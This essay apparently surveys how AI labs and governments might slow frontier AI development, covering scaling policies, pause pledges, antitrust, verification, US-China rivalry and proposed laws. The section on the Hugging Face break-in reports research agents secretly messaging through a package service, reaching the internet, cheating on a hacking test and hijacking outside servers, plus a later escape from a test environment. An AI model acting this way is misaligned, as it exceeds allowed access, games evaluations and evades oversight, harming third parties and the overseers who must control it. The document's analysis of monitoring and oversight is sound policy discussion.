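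The evidence is mixed. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would need before building more dangerous models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within eight months, and California later required such plans from large developers. But Anthropic had also said in early 2023 that it did not wish to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and in September 2026 Karpf wrote that the company was winning the race and "beating OpenAI at its own game."

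Ilya Sutskever tried to avoid the problem by staying out of the market. In June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI, he and two partners founded Safe Superintelligence, which planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Investors put in about $3 billion within a year. Having no customers protects the company from pressure to release products, but not from the fear that someone else will finish first. Meta hired away one of the co-founders in 2025, and later that year Sutskever said he now saw more value in releasing AI gradually, so that people could learn what it can do. A lab that works in private also gives its rivals no practices to copy.

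### Promises with an exit

OpenAI made the boldest written promise to hold back. In its 2018 charter, it said it feared that late-stage AGI development would become a race without time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It suggested the promise might apply once the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

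OpenAI has never invoked this clause. It could in principle have applied to Anthropic, since Sam Altman and Amodei both say they take extinction risk seriously and both run companies that expect to reach AGI soon. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is safety-conscious and how close that rival is to AGI, so it can keep competing without breaking its promise if it thinks it is ahead or that its rival is less careful.

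Anthropic's 2023 policy said the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place in time. This commitment did not depend on what other developers did. In October 2024, Anthropic added a footnote saying it might lower its safeguards if another developer were about to cross a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Hinton reasoned similarly about his own work when he said "somebody else would have" done it. If Anthropic did lower its safeguards, it would acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act.

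In April 2025, OpenAI added a similar exception to its Preparedness Framework, which bases the safeguards a model needs on how dangerous it is. OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the danger of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

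That last condition is weaker than it sounds. Suppose OpenAI thinks a model needs safeguards rated 8 out of 10, and a reckless rival releases one with safeguards rated 2. OpenAI could drop to 3 and still be more careful than the rival. If every lab had the same clause, the least careful lab would set the standard for all of them. The requirement to announce the change is more useful, because the public would at least know this was happening.

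In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause alone. Its explanation, quoted in part in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), was that "if one AI developer paused development to implement safety measures" and others carried on without strong safeguards, the world might be less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace. Anthropic divided its policy into steps it would take by itself and steps it recommended to the whole industry. It still promised to delay development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

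The argument may be sound, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it promised to pause anyway. By 2026 the company was much closer to having to give something up to keep that promise. Defenders could answer that Anthropic had hoped its rivals or the government would follow, and that changing the policy was more honest than leaving in place a promise it no longer meant to keep. California's SB 53 lets a large developer make such a change to its safety plan if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

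### What restraint has cost

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, partly because it feared setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race began anyway. By the time Anthropic opened Claude to the public in March 2023, ChatGPT was the product most people associated with AI. Anthropic had lost its chance to be first, and its restraint had delayed the race by a few months at most.

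Anthropic's decision about Claude Mythos in April 2026 probably did more good. Because the model was skilled at hacking, Anthropic gave access only to about a dozen large companies and some 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. OpenAI soon limited a cybersecurity model of its own to vetted users. This fits Amodei's theory, which predicts that rivals will copy precautions, but both companies also had reason to fear being blamed for a disaster.

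But Anthropic's own staff could keep using Mythos. Withholding a model from the public reduces misuse, though the lab can still use it to build the next one. As AI does more of the research, delaying a release does less to slow the race.

Refusing a customer hurt Anthropic more visibly. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million, and Claude became the first frontier model on the military's classified networks. The Pentagon then demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to let it be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had kept for firms linked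 to foreign adversaries.

Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the classified networks. Elon Musk's xAI had also accepted the Pentagon's terms. Altman said OpenAI's contract ruled out the same two uses, but critics said its wording let the Pentagon do anything the law allowed. He soon admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added stricter language on surveillance. OpenAI's head of robotics resigned over the agreement.

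The government therefore replaced Anthropic almost at once, as Palantir and others had replaced Google on Project Maven. Yet OpenAI felt it had to say it had the same limits as Anthropic, and Claude topped Apple's American chart of free apps that weekend. The contract was small beside Anthropic's annualised revenue, then about $14 billion. The supply-chain label put far more revenue at risk, because military contractors might have had to stop using Claude too. A federal judge in California blocked the government's measures in March while the case continued, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second version of the label. The dispute was about how the military may use AI, not how fast companies build it, and a company can refuse a customer without falling behind in research.

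### The break-in at Hugging Face

Slowing the research itself is a harder test of whether a company can hold back. OpenAI faced that test in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The company gives its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. It intended many of the agents to work in isolation, but they found they could leave each other notes in Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages. They also used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who later had to respond did not understand what was happening. In early July, the agents' activity crashed Artifactory. OpenAI rebuilt it, unintentionally erasing the notes, and resumed testing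 how well the models could hack.

One test, ExploitGym, requires an agent to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks mentioned on the agents' new message board. Agents searched the internet for solutions, and from 10 July they used leaked credentials and previously unknown flaws to take control of Hugging Face's servers. The evaluator METR, which investigated independently, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

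Most of these agents had already obtained the right answers by cheating. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the grader to check their method as well, so they kept looking for a way to pass. The grader did not check their method, and the break-in did not improve any agent's score. Some agents refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical".

OpenAI already had a monitoring system that could have stopped the attack. It checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct and would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but OpenAI had not been running it on these tests. An agent was also over 100 times less likely to attack the infrastructure when OpenAI used the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT. Holding back a release would not have helped, because the attack happened during internal tests,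 which had weaker safeguards than the public product.

### What OpenAI stopped, and for how long

News reports differed over whether OpenAI had paused its training or only its tests. It paused parts of both, at different times. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* and an earlier statement, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), describe four restrictions:

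- *Hacking tests*: OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs on 19 July, when it detected the agents' activity.
- *Research with tools*: it then paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited form of code execution fairly quickly and reviewed the other work case by case.
- *Training for release*: it stopped reinforcement learning, a stage that improves a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
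- *The largest run*: it put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold, and the run was still on hold on 26 August.

OpenAI's announcement on 18 August described the two-week stop in the past tense, so it was probably over before most people heard of it. OpenAI wrote in its policy newsletter that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". Smaller training runs continued throughout.

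A second worry kept some work on hold for longer. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, its next major model, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework. The 2025 version of the framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI wrote stricter security rules and let the Astra work that met them go ahead, while a significant number of other tasks waited. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was also rewriting the framework. OpenAI was changing its rules as they began to restrict its work, as Anthropic had done in February.

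Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's safety and alignment work, said in an August interview quoted by Forkast that "we are very far from everything running back to normal." But the restrictions do not seem to have slowed research much. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said experiments per researcher reached a record in mid-August, during the slowdown. The company released Astra to the public on 3 September, less than four weeks after its warning. Five days later it announced that a more powerful, unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

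OpenAI may have kept to the pause when it began training a model stronger than Astra on 28 August. Its August statements restricted reinforcement learning and the use of models with tools, but did not mention pretraining, which comes earlier. If the new run was pretraining, the pause did not cover it, but if it was the large reinforcement-learning run, OpenAI ended the hold within two days of telling the public it was still in force. Either way, OpenAI was building a stronger model less than six weeks after discovering the break-in.

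The permanent safeguards may slow OpenAI's work more than the pause did. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring needs roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the models it monitors. On a fixed computing budget, that would reduce the monitored work by a sixth, equivalent to losing two months in every year. OpenAI accepted this burden without any agreement that its competitors would do the same.

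The safeguards did not work at first. In late September, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that agents had again got out of a secure test environment and that OpenAI had paused training once more. The second pause shows that OpenAI was at least checking whether its fix worked, but it had restarted training before it knew.

Competitors did not follow OpenAI's first pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that four days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic had said the safeguards in its own 186-page report made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, called OpenAI's decision a positive sign and argued that pacing should mean taking as long as it takes to meet a reasonable standard of safety. Several of OpenAI's senior safety staff had recently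 left, and Andrew Freedman of the AI safety non-profit Fathom thought the company would have lost even more researchers without a pause. If Freedman is right, the threat of resignations gave OpenAI a commercial reason to slow down.

### Pachocki's "extreme caution"

On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that internal results led him to expect recent progress to continue into recursive self-improvement. He expected jumps in capability over the next few years at least as large as those since 2023, and called for "extreme caution". He wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but he thought the danger also required broader intervention.

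This goes further than Anthropic's February policy, because Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company would hold back even if others did not. But he gave no test for "as needed". OpenAI had just released Astra and begun training its successor, so he evidently did not think it needed to hold back yet.

Pachocki also gave a reason for continuing that does not depend on profit. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he said the best argument for quickly training much smarter models is that people will need them to defend against other AI, for example by protecting infrastructure and stopping rogue agents. The argument has some force, since many other developers will soon have models that can hack as well as OpenAI's. But every lab can make the same argument, and each new defensive model could itself escape. Pachocki himself warned that the need for defence must not become "an excuse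 for recklessness".

### What Anthropic bound itself to

Amodei's first essay on pacing appeared six days after Pachocki's. Amodei thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones they had then. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show many of the faults that researchers need to understand, so he believed even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents as badly aligned as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wanted every lab to behave as if the break-in had happened to it.

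In the essay, Anthropic committed only to admitting embedded evaluators. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Anthropic agreed terms with METR in October. In November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as they would without AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

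Karpf doubts that such evaluators can restrain a company that invites them in. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf answers that banks accept supervisors because the government requires them to and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth of what the employees at the next desk earn, he expects them to apply for jobs at Anthropic. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books. He thinks all of Amodei's proposals favour Anthropic and that the company will revise them if they hinder it.

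Karpf is right that METR cannot make Anthropic stop anything. His prediction about staff is less certain, since Joe Benton and Josh Engels both left frontier labs for METR. Evaluators without authority can still be useful if they publish what they find. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can sustain a slower pace only if each quickly notices when the other speeds up. METR's finding is the kind of information a rival would need. But a company that can end the arrangement at any time is most likely to do so when the evaluators have something damaging to report.

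Anthropic made larger sacrifices in November. In his second essay, published on the 30th, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November until at least January, to improve its alignment and make it harder to steal. It had also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and stopped general release of new ones. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company had used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that dozens of technical staff had already moved from building models to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were following, including several senior leaders.

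Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial". He argues that the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up about half of it. The delay is also less than a twelfth of 18 months, the midpoint of the one to two years that he thought could greatly reduce the risk.

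### How much a 14-day wait slows things down

The November essay also contained the first limit a lab had set on its own recursive self-improvement. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment. He wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen.

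The wait delays research by less than its full length, because Anthropic's staff can keep using the previous model. If the new model would double the speed of research, staff could have done the work of a 14-day wait in 7 days, so the company loses 7 days. The loss is smaller if the new model is less of an improvement.

| Length of the wait | Research 20% faster with the new model | 50% faster | Twice as fast |
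|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 days | 5 days | 7 days |
| 60 days | 10 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 15 days | 30 days | 45 days |

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, can hardly find words for how small the offer is. He supposes that Anthropic could lose control of its AI after six more generations of models. Waiting 14 days with each generation would then give humanity 84 extra days. Even that figure is too high, because it assumes that research stops completely during each wait. If research continued during the waits and each new model doubled the speed of research, the six waits would add only 42 days.

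The wait may still be useful, because two weeks of testing might catch some faults before a model starts shaping its successor. The Hugging Face agents misbehaved for two months before OpenAI understood what they were doing. Safety and security teams can use the new model from the first day. But if the law should require 60 to 90 days, Anthropic is waiting less than a quarter of the time Amodei thinks necessary. Häggström argues that a company on course to destroy the world should delay whenever it can, whatever its competitors do.

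Anthropic had gone public earlier that month, and its shares rose by 7 to 8 per cent on the morning the delay was announced. The rise may not show that a company can hold back without losing investors' support. Nolan notes that rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a major breakthrough in defeating encryption, so investors may have bought the shares because they thought the company was further ahead than they had realised.

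The news did less to satisfy Anthropic's critics in AI safety. Earlier in November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Coxon was among the speakers.

### Should a company stop alone?

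Some of those critics want Anthropic to stop altogether. The blogger Scott Alexander named their position SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", and argued against it in the autumn of 2026. According to his reply in Pace (2026), *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, his first choice is a pause that includes everyone, and his second is a pause among the companies that care most about alignment. If both fail, he wants careful companies to keep the option of building powerful AI as far ahead of the others as they can. They would then use their lead to make it safe and release it just before a less careful rival caught up.

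Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Alexander's plan is practically the same as that of people who openly want their own side to dominate. He says both groups believe they are the good guys and must therefore get to powerful AI first. Alexander's plan also depends on a lead that may not exist. If the leading labs are only a few months apart, the winner will have little time for safety work and a reason to cut precautions, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

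In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), Mowshowitz writes that people need "a damn good reason" to keep building something that might kill everyone. Like Alexander, he wants a global pause, and he thinks their practical differences are smaller than they appear. Neither can say with confidence what OpenAI, Google and xAI would do if Anthropic stopped.

A company could test whether its rivals would join a pause without leaving the race for good. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that one lab stop its frontier training on terms it defines for itself, move its researchers to alignment and products, and invite others to join. If nobody does, it starts training again. This limits what the company can lose and answers the argument in Anthropic's February policy, which was about a company that stops while everyone else carries on indefinitely.

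Fudenberg and Koh's model gives the idea some support, since the leader in their numerical example lost very little by slowing down alone. Real losses could be much larger, especially if a few months' lead in automated research becomes permanent. The company would also have to decide whether its rivals had really responded. Irving admits that the evidence for this would be ambiguous and that companies do not usually act on such evidence. He therefore doubts that persuading a company to promise a conditional pause is easier than persuading it simply to pause.

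Anthropic's delay is a small version of Irving's experiment. The company has paused one training run for a limited time and moved some of its best capabilities researchers to safety work, but it has not made the restart depend on what its rivals do. OpenAI echoed Amodei's call for guardrails the day he published his essay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). If OpenAI or another rival also delays a training run before January, that will be better evidence against the iron law than another endorsement of guardrails.

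## Can rival companies and governments agree to slow down?

Anthropic put off training its next model in November 2026 and asked its rivals for nothing in return. It could instead have made a conditional commitment, which is a promise to slow down or stop if named others do the same.

### How "we will if you will" works

In the assurance game described earlier, where a disaster means losing 200 points, a lab that is careful without knowing what its rival will do gets 50 points if the rival is careful too and loses 40 if it isn't. To choose care over racing, the lab has to be more than 80 per cent sure that the rival will be careful. Suppose the lab instead promises to be careful only if the rival is, and can see what the rival does in time to respond. It then gets 50 if the rival accepts and 0 if both end up racing. It would also have got 0 if both had raced without any offer, so it can make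 the offer without trusting the rival.

The promise can also work in the prisoner's dilemma, where a disaster means a loss of 50 points. Both labs get 50 if they accept and 30 if either refuses. But here a lab that accepts and then races in secret gets 70 if nobody notices and 30 if its rival notices in time, so it gains by cheating unless the chance of discovery is above one-half. When the loss from a disaster is 200, secret racing is worth only 40, so a lab has no reason to cheat even if nobody checks. Inspections would still help, because its rivals cannot see how much it fears a disaster.

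The labs also need to know exactly when a promise to pause takes effect. "We would support a pause if others did" leaves every lab waiting for the others. A usable promise might be to start no training run above a stated size for six months if five named rivals sign the same text by 1 March and admit the same inspectors.

If an agreement to slow down requires too few labs to sign, the others may overtake those that do, but if it requires every lab, one refusal is enough to stop it. Suppose each of six labs has an independent 80 per cent chance of signing. There is then a 26 per cent chance that all six sign and a 66 per cent chance that at least five do. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and thirty years later several still have not, including the United States and China.

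### Who has offered to stop

In September 2025 Michaël Trazzi, a film-maker and former AI safety researcher, went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office. He wanted Demis Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if the other major AI companies agreed to stop too. Guido Reichstadter, who was fasting outside Anthropic's San Francisco office, asked that company to stop immediately. DeepMind did not make the promise Trazzi wanted.

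At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to join. "I think so," he answered, according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), and added that he had always hoped the labs would collaborate scientifically as AGI approached. But the question was hypothetical, and he did not commit DeepMind to anything.

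In its 4 June report, *When AI Builds Itself*, Anthropic said the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" (The Online Citizen, *Anthropic urges global AI pause as self-improving systems edge closer*, 2026). The company favoured a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" agreed to stop on the same terms (Fortune, 2026).

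Nobody has met the conditions of either offer, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Anthropic's condition does not specify which labs, or how many, would be enough. Hassabis and Anthropic both spoke in favour of a joint pause within five months of each other, but neither published terms for the other to sign. Amodei has since called pausing undesirable as well as infeasible, so it is unclear whether Anthropic would still accept a pause if its rivals proposed one. The *Pacing the Frontier* signatories asked for the means to slow down but did not offer to do so.

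### What competition law allows

An agreement between rival AI companies to slow down could violate American antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids companies to make agreements that restrain trade, and executives who agree with rivals to limit output can go to prison for up to ten years. Companies would struggle to defend such an agreement by citing good intentions. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978, ruling that competitors cannot defend a restraint of trade by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

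There are good reasons for this strictness. In 1969 American carmakers settled a government lawsuit that accused them of conspiring to delay pollution controls, a slowdown that would have harmed everyone else. A court might be more lenient toward a pause meant to prevent a catastrophe, but executives would have to sign the agreement before knowing how the court would rule. Even a public offer carries some risk, since the Federal Trade Commission has taken action against companies that only invited a rival to collude.

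Competition law still leaves labs some room to act together. They can usually cooperate on safety tests, and courts protect competitors who lobby together for a new law. Companies that obey a limit set by the government are not making an agreement with each other, and Congress could also exempt a private agreement from competition law. Competition law is therefore a good reason to involve the government, and it does not justify a lab's opposition to government limits.

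### Checking that a rival has slowed down

A frontier training run needs a vast number of specialised chips and as much electricity as a city, so the building that houses it is hard to hide. Inspectors could count the chips and examine records of how they had been used. But Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* notes that the scale of this infrastructure also complicates monitoring a slowdown. As Korzekwa noted, it is hard to tell from outside what a data centre is being used for.

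A limit on computing power would also weaken with time. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a lab that kept to a fixed limit for two years could by the end build a model that would have needed eight times as much computing power at the start. AI that speeds up research would probably make methods improve faster. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit or measure what the models can do.

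Labs can hide finished models as well. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* quotes the policy commentator Dave Kasten, who pointed out in June 2026 that Anthropic staff had been using Mythos for about a month before the US government knew about it. An agreement that covered only public releases would not have covered Mythos during that time, when it could already help build its successor.

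Governments cannot always find the chips. In December, members of Congress questioned Jensen Huang about Nvidia chips reaching China through a company called Megaspeed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Huang said he had been unaware of it. If Nvidia can lose track of its own chips, foreign inspectors would struggle to be sure they had found them all.

Inspectors would only have to catch cheating before it produced a large lead. If the leaders are months apart, an embedded evaluator who noticed a secret training run within two weeks might be quick enough. METR now has evaluators inside Anthropic, but a deal between countries would be much harder because each would have to let the other's inspectors near its most valuable technology. Even advocates of a treaty against superintelligence concede that this could leak secrets.

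### Laggards and investors

A pause among the leaders gives everyone else time to catch up. Some of the developers behind them publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify and nobody can recall. Further training at frontier scale would still require large data centres, so an agreement could cover the laggards by limiting how those centres are used. But it would have to include these developers before they reached the front.

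In July 2026 Hassabis proposed an AI watchdog modelled on the industry-funded body that polices Wall Street. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that labs would at first share models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, no frontier model from any country could be sold in the United States without passing them. Access to the American market would give a Chinese lab a commercial reason to comply, though it could still use a failed model at home.

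He has also objected to a long moratorium. If chips kept improving during it, many more people could afford to train a dangerous model when it ended, and they would not know each other as today's few leaders do. This is a strong argument against stopping AI for ten years without restricting chip-making. It is a weaker argument against pacing, which does not have to end with a sudden rush.

Persuading investors to accept a slowdown may be harder than satisfying inspectors. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's draft share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, while OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Suppose a lab has $100 billion of chips that last five years. Leaving them idle for a year would waste $20 billion, but the lab could avoid much of that loss by using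 them to serve customers. A 1 per cent fall in a $2 trillion valuation would also cost shareholders $20 billion. These valuations depend on what future models will earn, so investors may worry more about a slowdown in developing those models than about idle chips.

A joint slowdown should frighten investors less than one company slowing down alone, because no rival would be taking customers from the companies that slowed. Sam Altman has already put off selling OpenAI's shares to the public until the company can "make confident safety decisions", which suggests that executives can ask investors to wait. OpenAI could afford that delay partly because private investors were still offering it money.

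### Can the United States slow down if China will not?

On the day Jacob Coxon resigned, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios. He added that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters".

A fuller version of the argument against slowing down starts with how close China is to the United States. Neo Research, an AI safety group in Asia, judged in mid-2026 that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was three to six months behind the Western frontier, according to Transformer. Washington can order American labs to stop but not Chinese ones, so a six-month American pause could give the lead to a government that censors its citizens and would have powerful new ways to watch them. If AI were improving itself by then, the United States might never catch up. China could also sign an agreement and break it, as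 the Soviet Union did with the biological weapons convention, and this time there might be no way to recover. Because the country that is behind gains most when its rival stops, Americans have a reason to doubt any Chinese promise.

Amodei accepts much of this. He writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he proposes both safety talks with China and continued limits on chip exports. A larger American lead would give democracies more time to be careful. But China may be less willing to negotiate with a country that is trying to keep it behind.

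The argument is strongest against a full stop by the United States alone. If America leads by three to six months and stops, it loses its lead in that time. If American labs slow to two-thirds of their speed while China continues at full speed, the lead lasts for 9 to 18 months. It would last longer if Chinese labs depend partly on copying American models, since there would be less to copy.

Bessent's argument hardly applies to a conditional commitment, which would require America to slow down only if China did. He predicts that China won't pause, but nobody has offered it such a deal. A Chinese official could make the same argument for racing, with the countries reversed. And if neither country can control the system it builds, it matters much less which one builds it first.

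Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, thinks talk of a race has done much to create one. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he argued that there was little evidence of a Chinese national drive for superintelligence. He said that American companies and politicians had promoted the idea, which helped them resist regulation, and that their claims could come true by persuading China that it had to race. The assurance game shows how this could happen. With the loss from a disaster set at 200, both sides hold back if each is 85 per cent confident that the other will be careful. If speeches about winning lower that confidence to 75 per cent, both race, even though their preferences haven't changed.

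Chinese policy gives his view some support. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims mainly to spread AI through the economy, with a target of 70 per cent adoption in key areas by 2027. A month earlier, China had proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. But these policies date from before models did much of the work of building their successors. They do not rule out an effort to catch up, and they do not show what Chinese companies want. The founder of DeepSeek has said his goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has talked openly of superintelligence. In June 2026, Transformer relayed a report that at least seven Chinese universities with military ties were seeking advanced Nvidia chips through brokers and rented computing.

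Distrust also affects how rivals interpret offers to slow down. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares only days before it called for a pause. A Chinese lab might reasonably ask whether the American company wanted a slowdown or good publicity before the sale.

The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded. A hotline could stop one side from mistaking the other's runaway AI agents for an attack, but it does not limit what anyone builds. Washington and Moscow agreed on their own hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August. But they had been negotiating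 over tests for years, and there are no publicly known negotiations over the speed of AI development.

### The White House Accord

Xi's visit also led indirectly to an agreement among American companies. According to *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026), Mark Zuckerberg sat beside House Speaker Mike Johnson at the state dinner and left with the idea of a safety pact. He discussed it with Huang and sent round a draft. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses his preferred name for AI. Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI, Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to the accord, but their companies did not sign it.

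Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

- *Internal controls*: companies monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training as well as in use, and make sure they do not hack other systems.
- *An internal team*: it checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
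- *An outside auditor*: an independent evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- *A board committee*: independent directors oversee the work and receive the auditors' reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty or penalty. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) adds that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings to themselves. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

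The original text had no deadlines, but the White House published some on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each company has to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards in place, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review its compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

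None of these commitments slows anyone down. The accord is useful for pacing because of its auditors and regular meetings, which rivals would need if they later agreed on a limit. Zuckerberg mocked his competitors' talk of doom in July, and two months later he wrote a safety text that Amodei could sign. It was easy to agree on because it required so little of the signatories.

### What Congress could require

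Trump had already signed an executive order in June that lets the government test the most advanced AI models for security risks for up to a month before release, if their developers agree. He had postponed a similar order less than two weeks earlier because he feared it would weaken America's technological lead, according to Newsday (2026).

Members of Congress have proposed going further. Hashim and colleagues compare three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. A fourth proposal, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence.

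| Proposal | Sponsors | Main controls | Effect on pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Trahan | Independent organisations evaluate models, with no binding federal safety standards | Could stop a particular model |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff | Developers need approval to release an advanced model | Could delay releases |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies test models before internal or public use | Could limit the growth of capabilities directly |
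| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders and Casar | Outlaws superintelligence and systems with listed "precursor" traits | Would pause advanced development |

The SAFE AI Act is the most relevant to the race between labs. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into building frontier models. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. The limits would apply to every American lab at once, so none would fall behind the others by obeying. Developers would also be liable for harm to outsiders from their models' unintended actions, which would make careless haste more expensive.

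But most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, CAISI could not limit the pace until July 2028. In September 2026 Amodei feared that agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. The Commerce Secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately, which would help in a crisis but is a crude substitute for limiting the pace.

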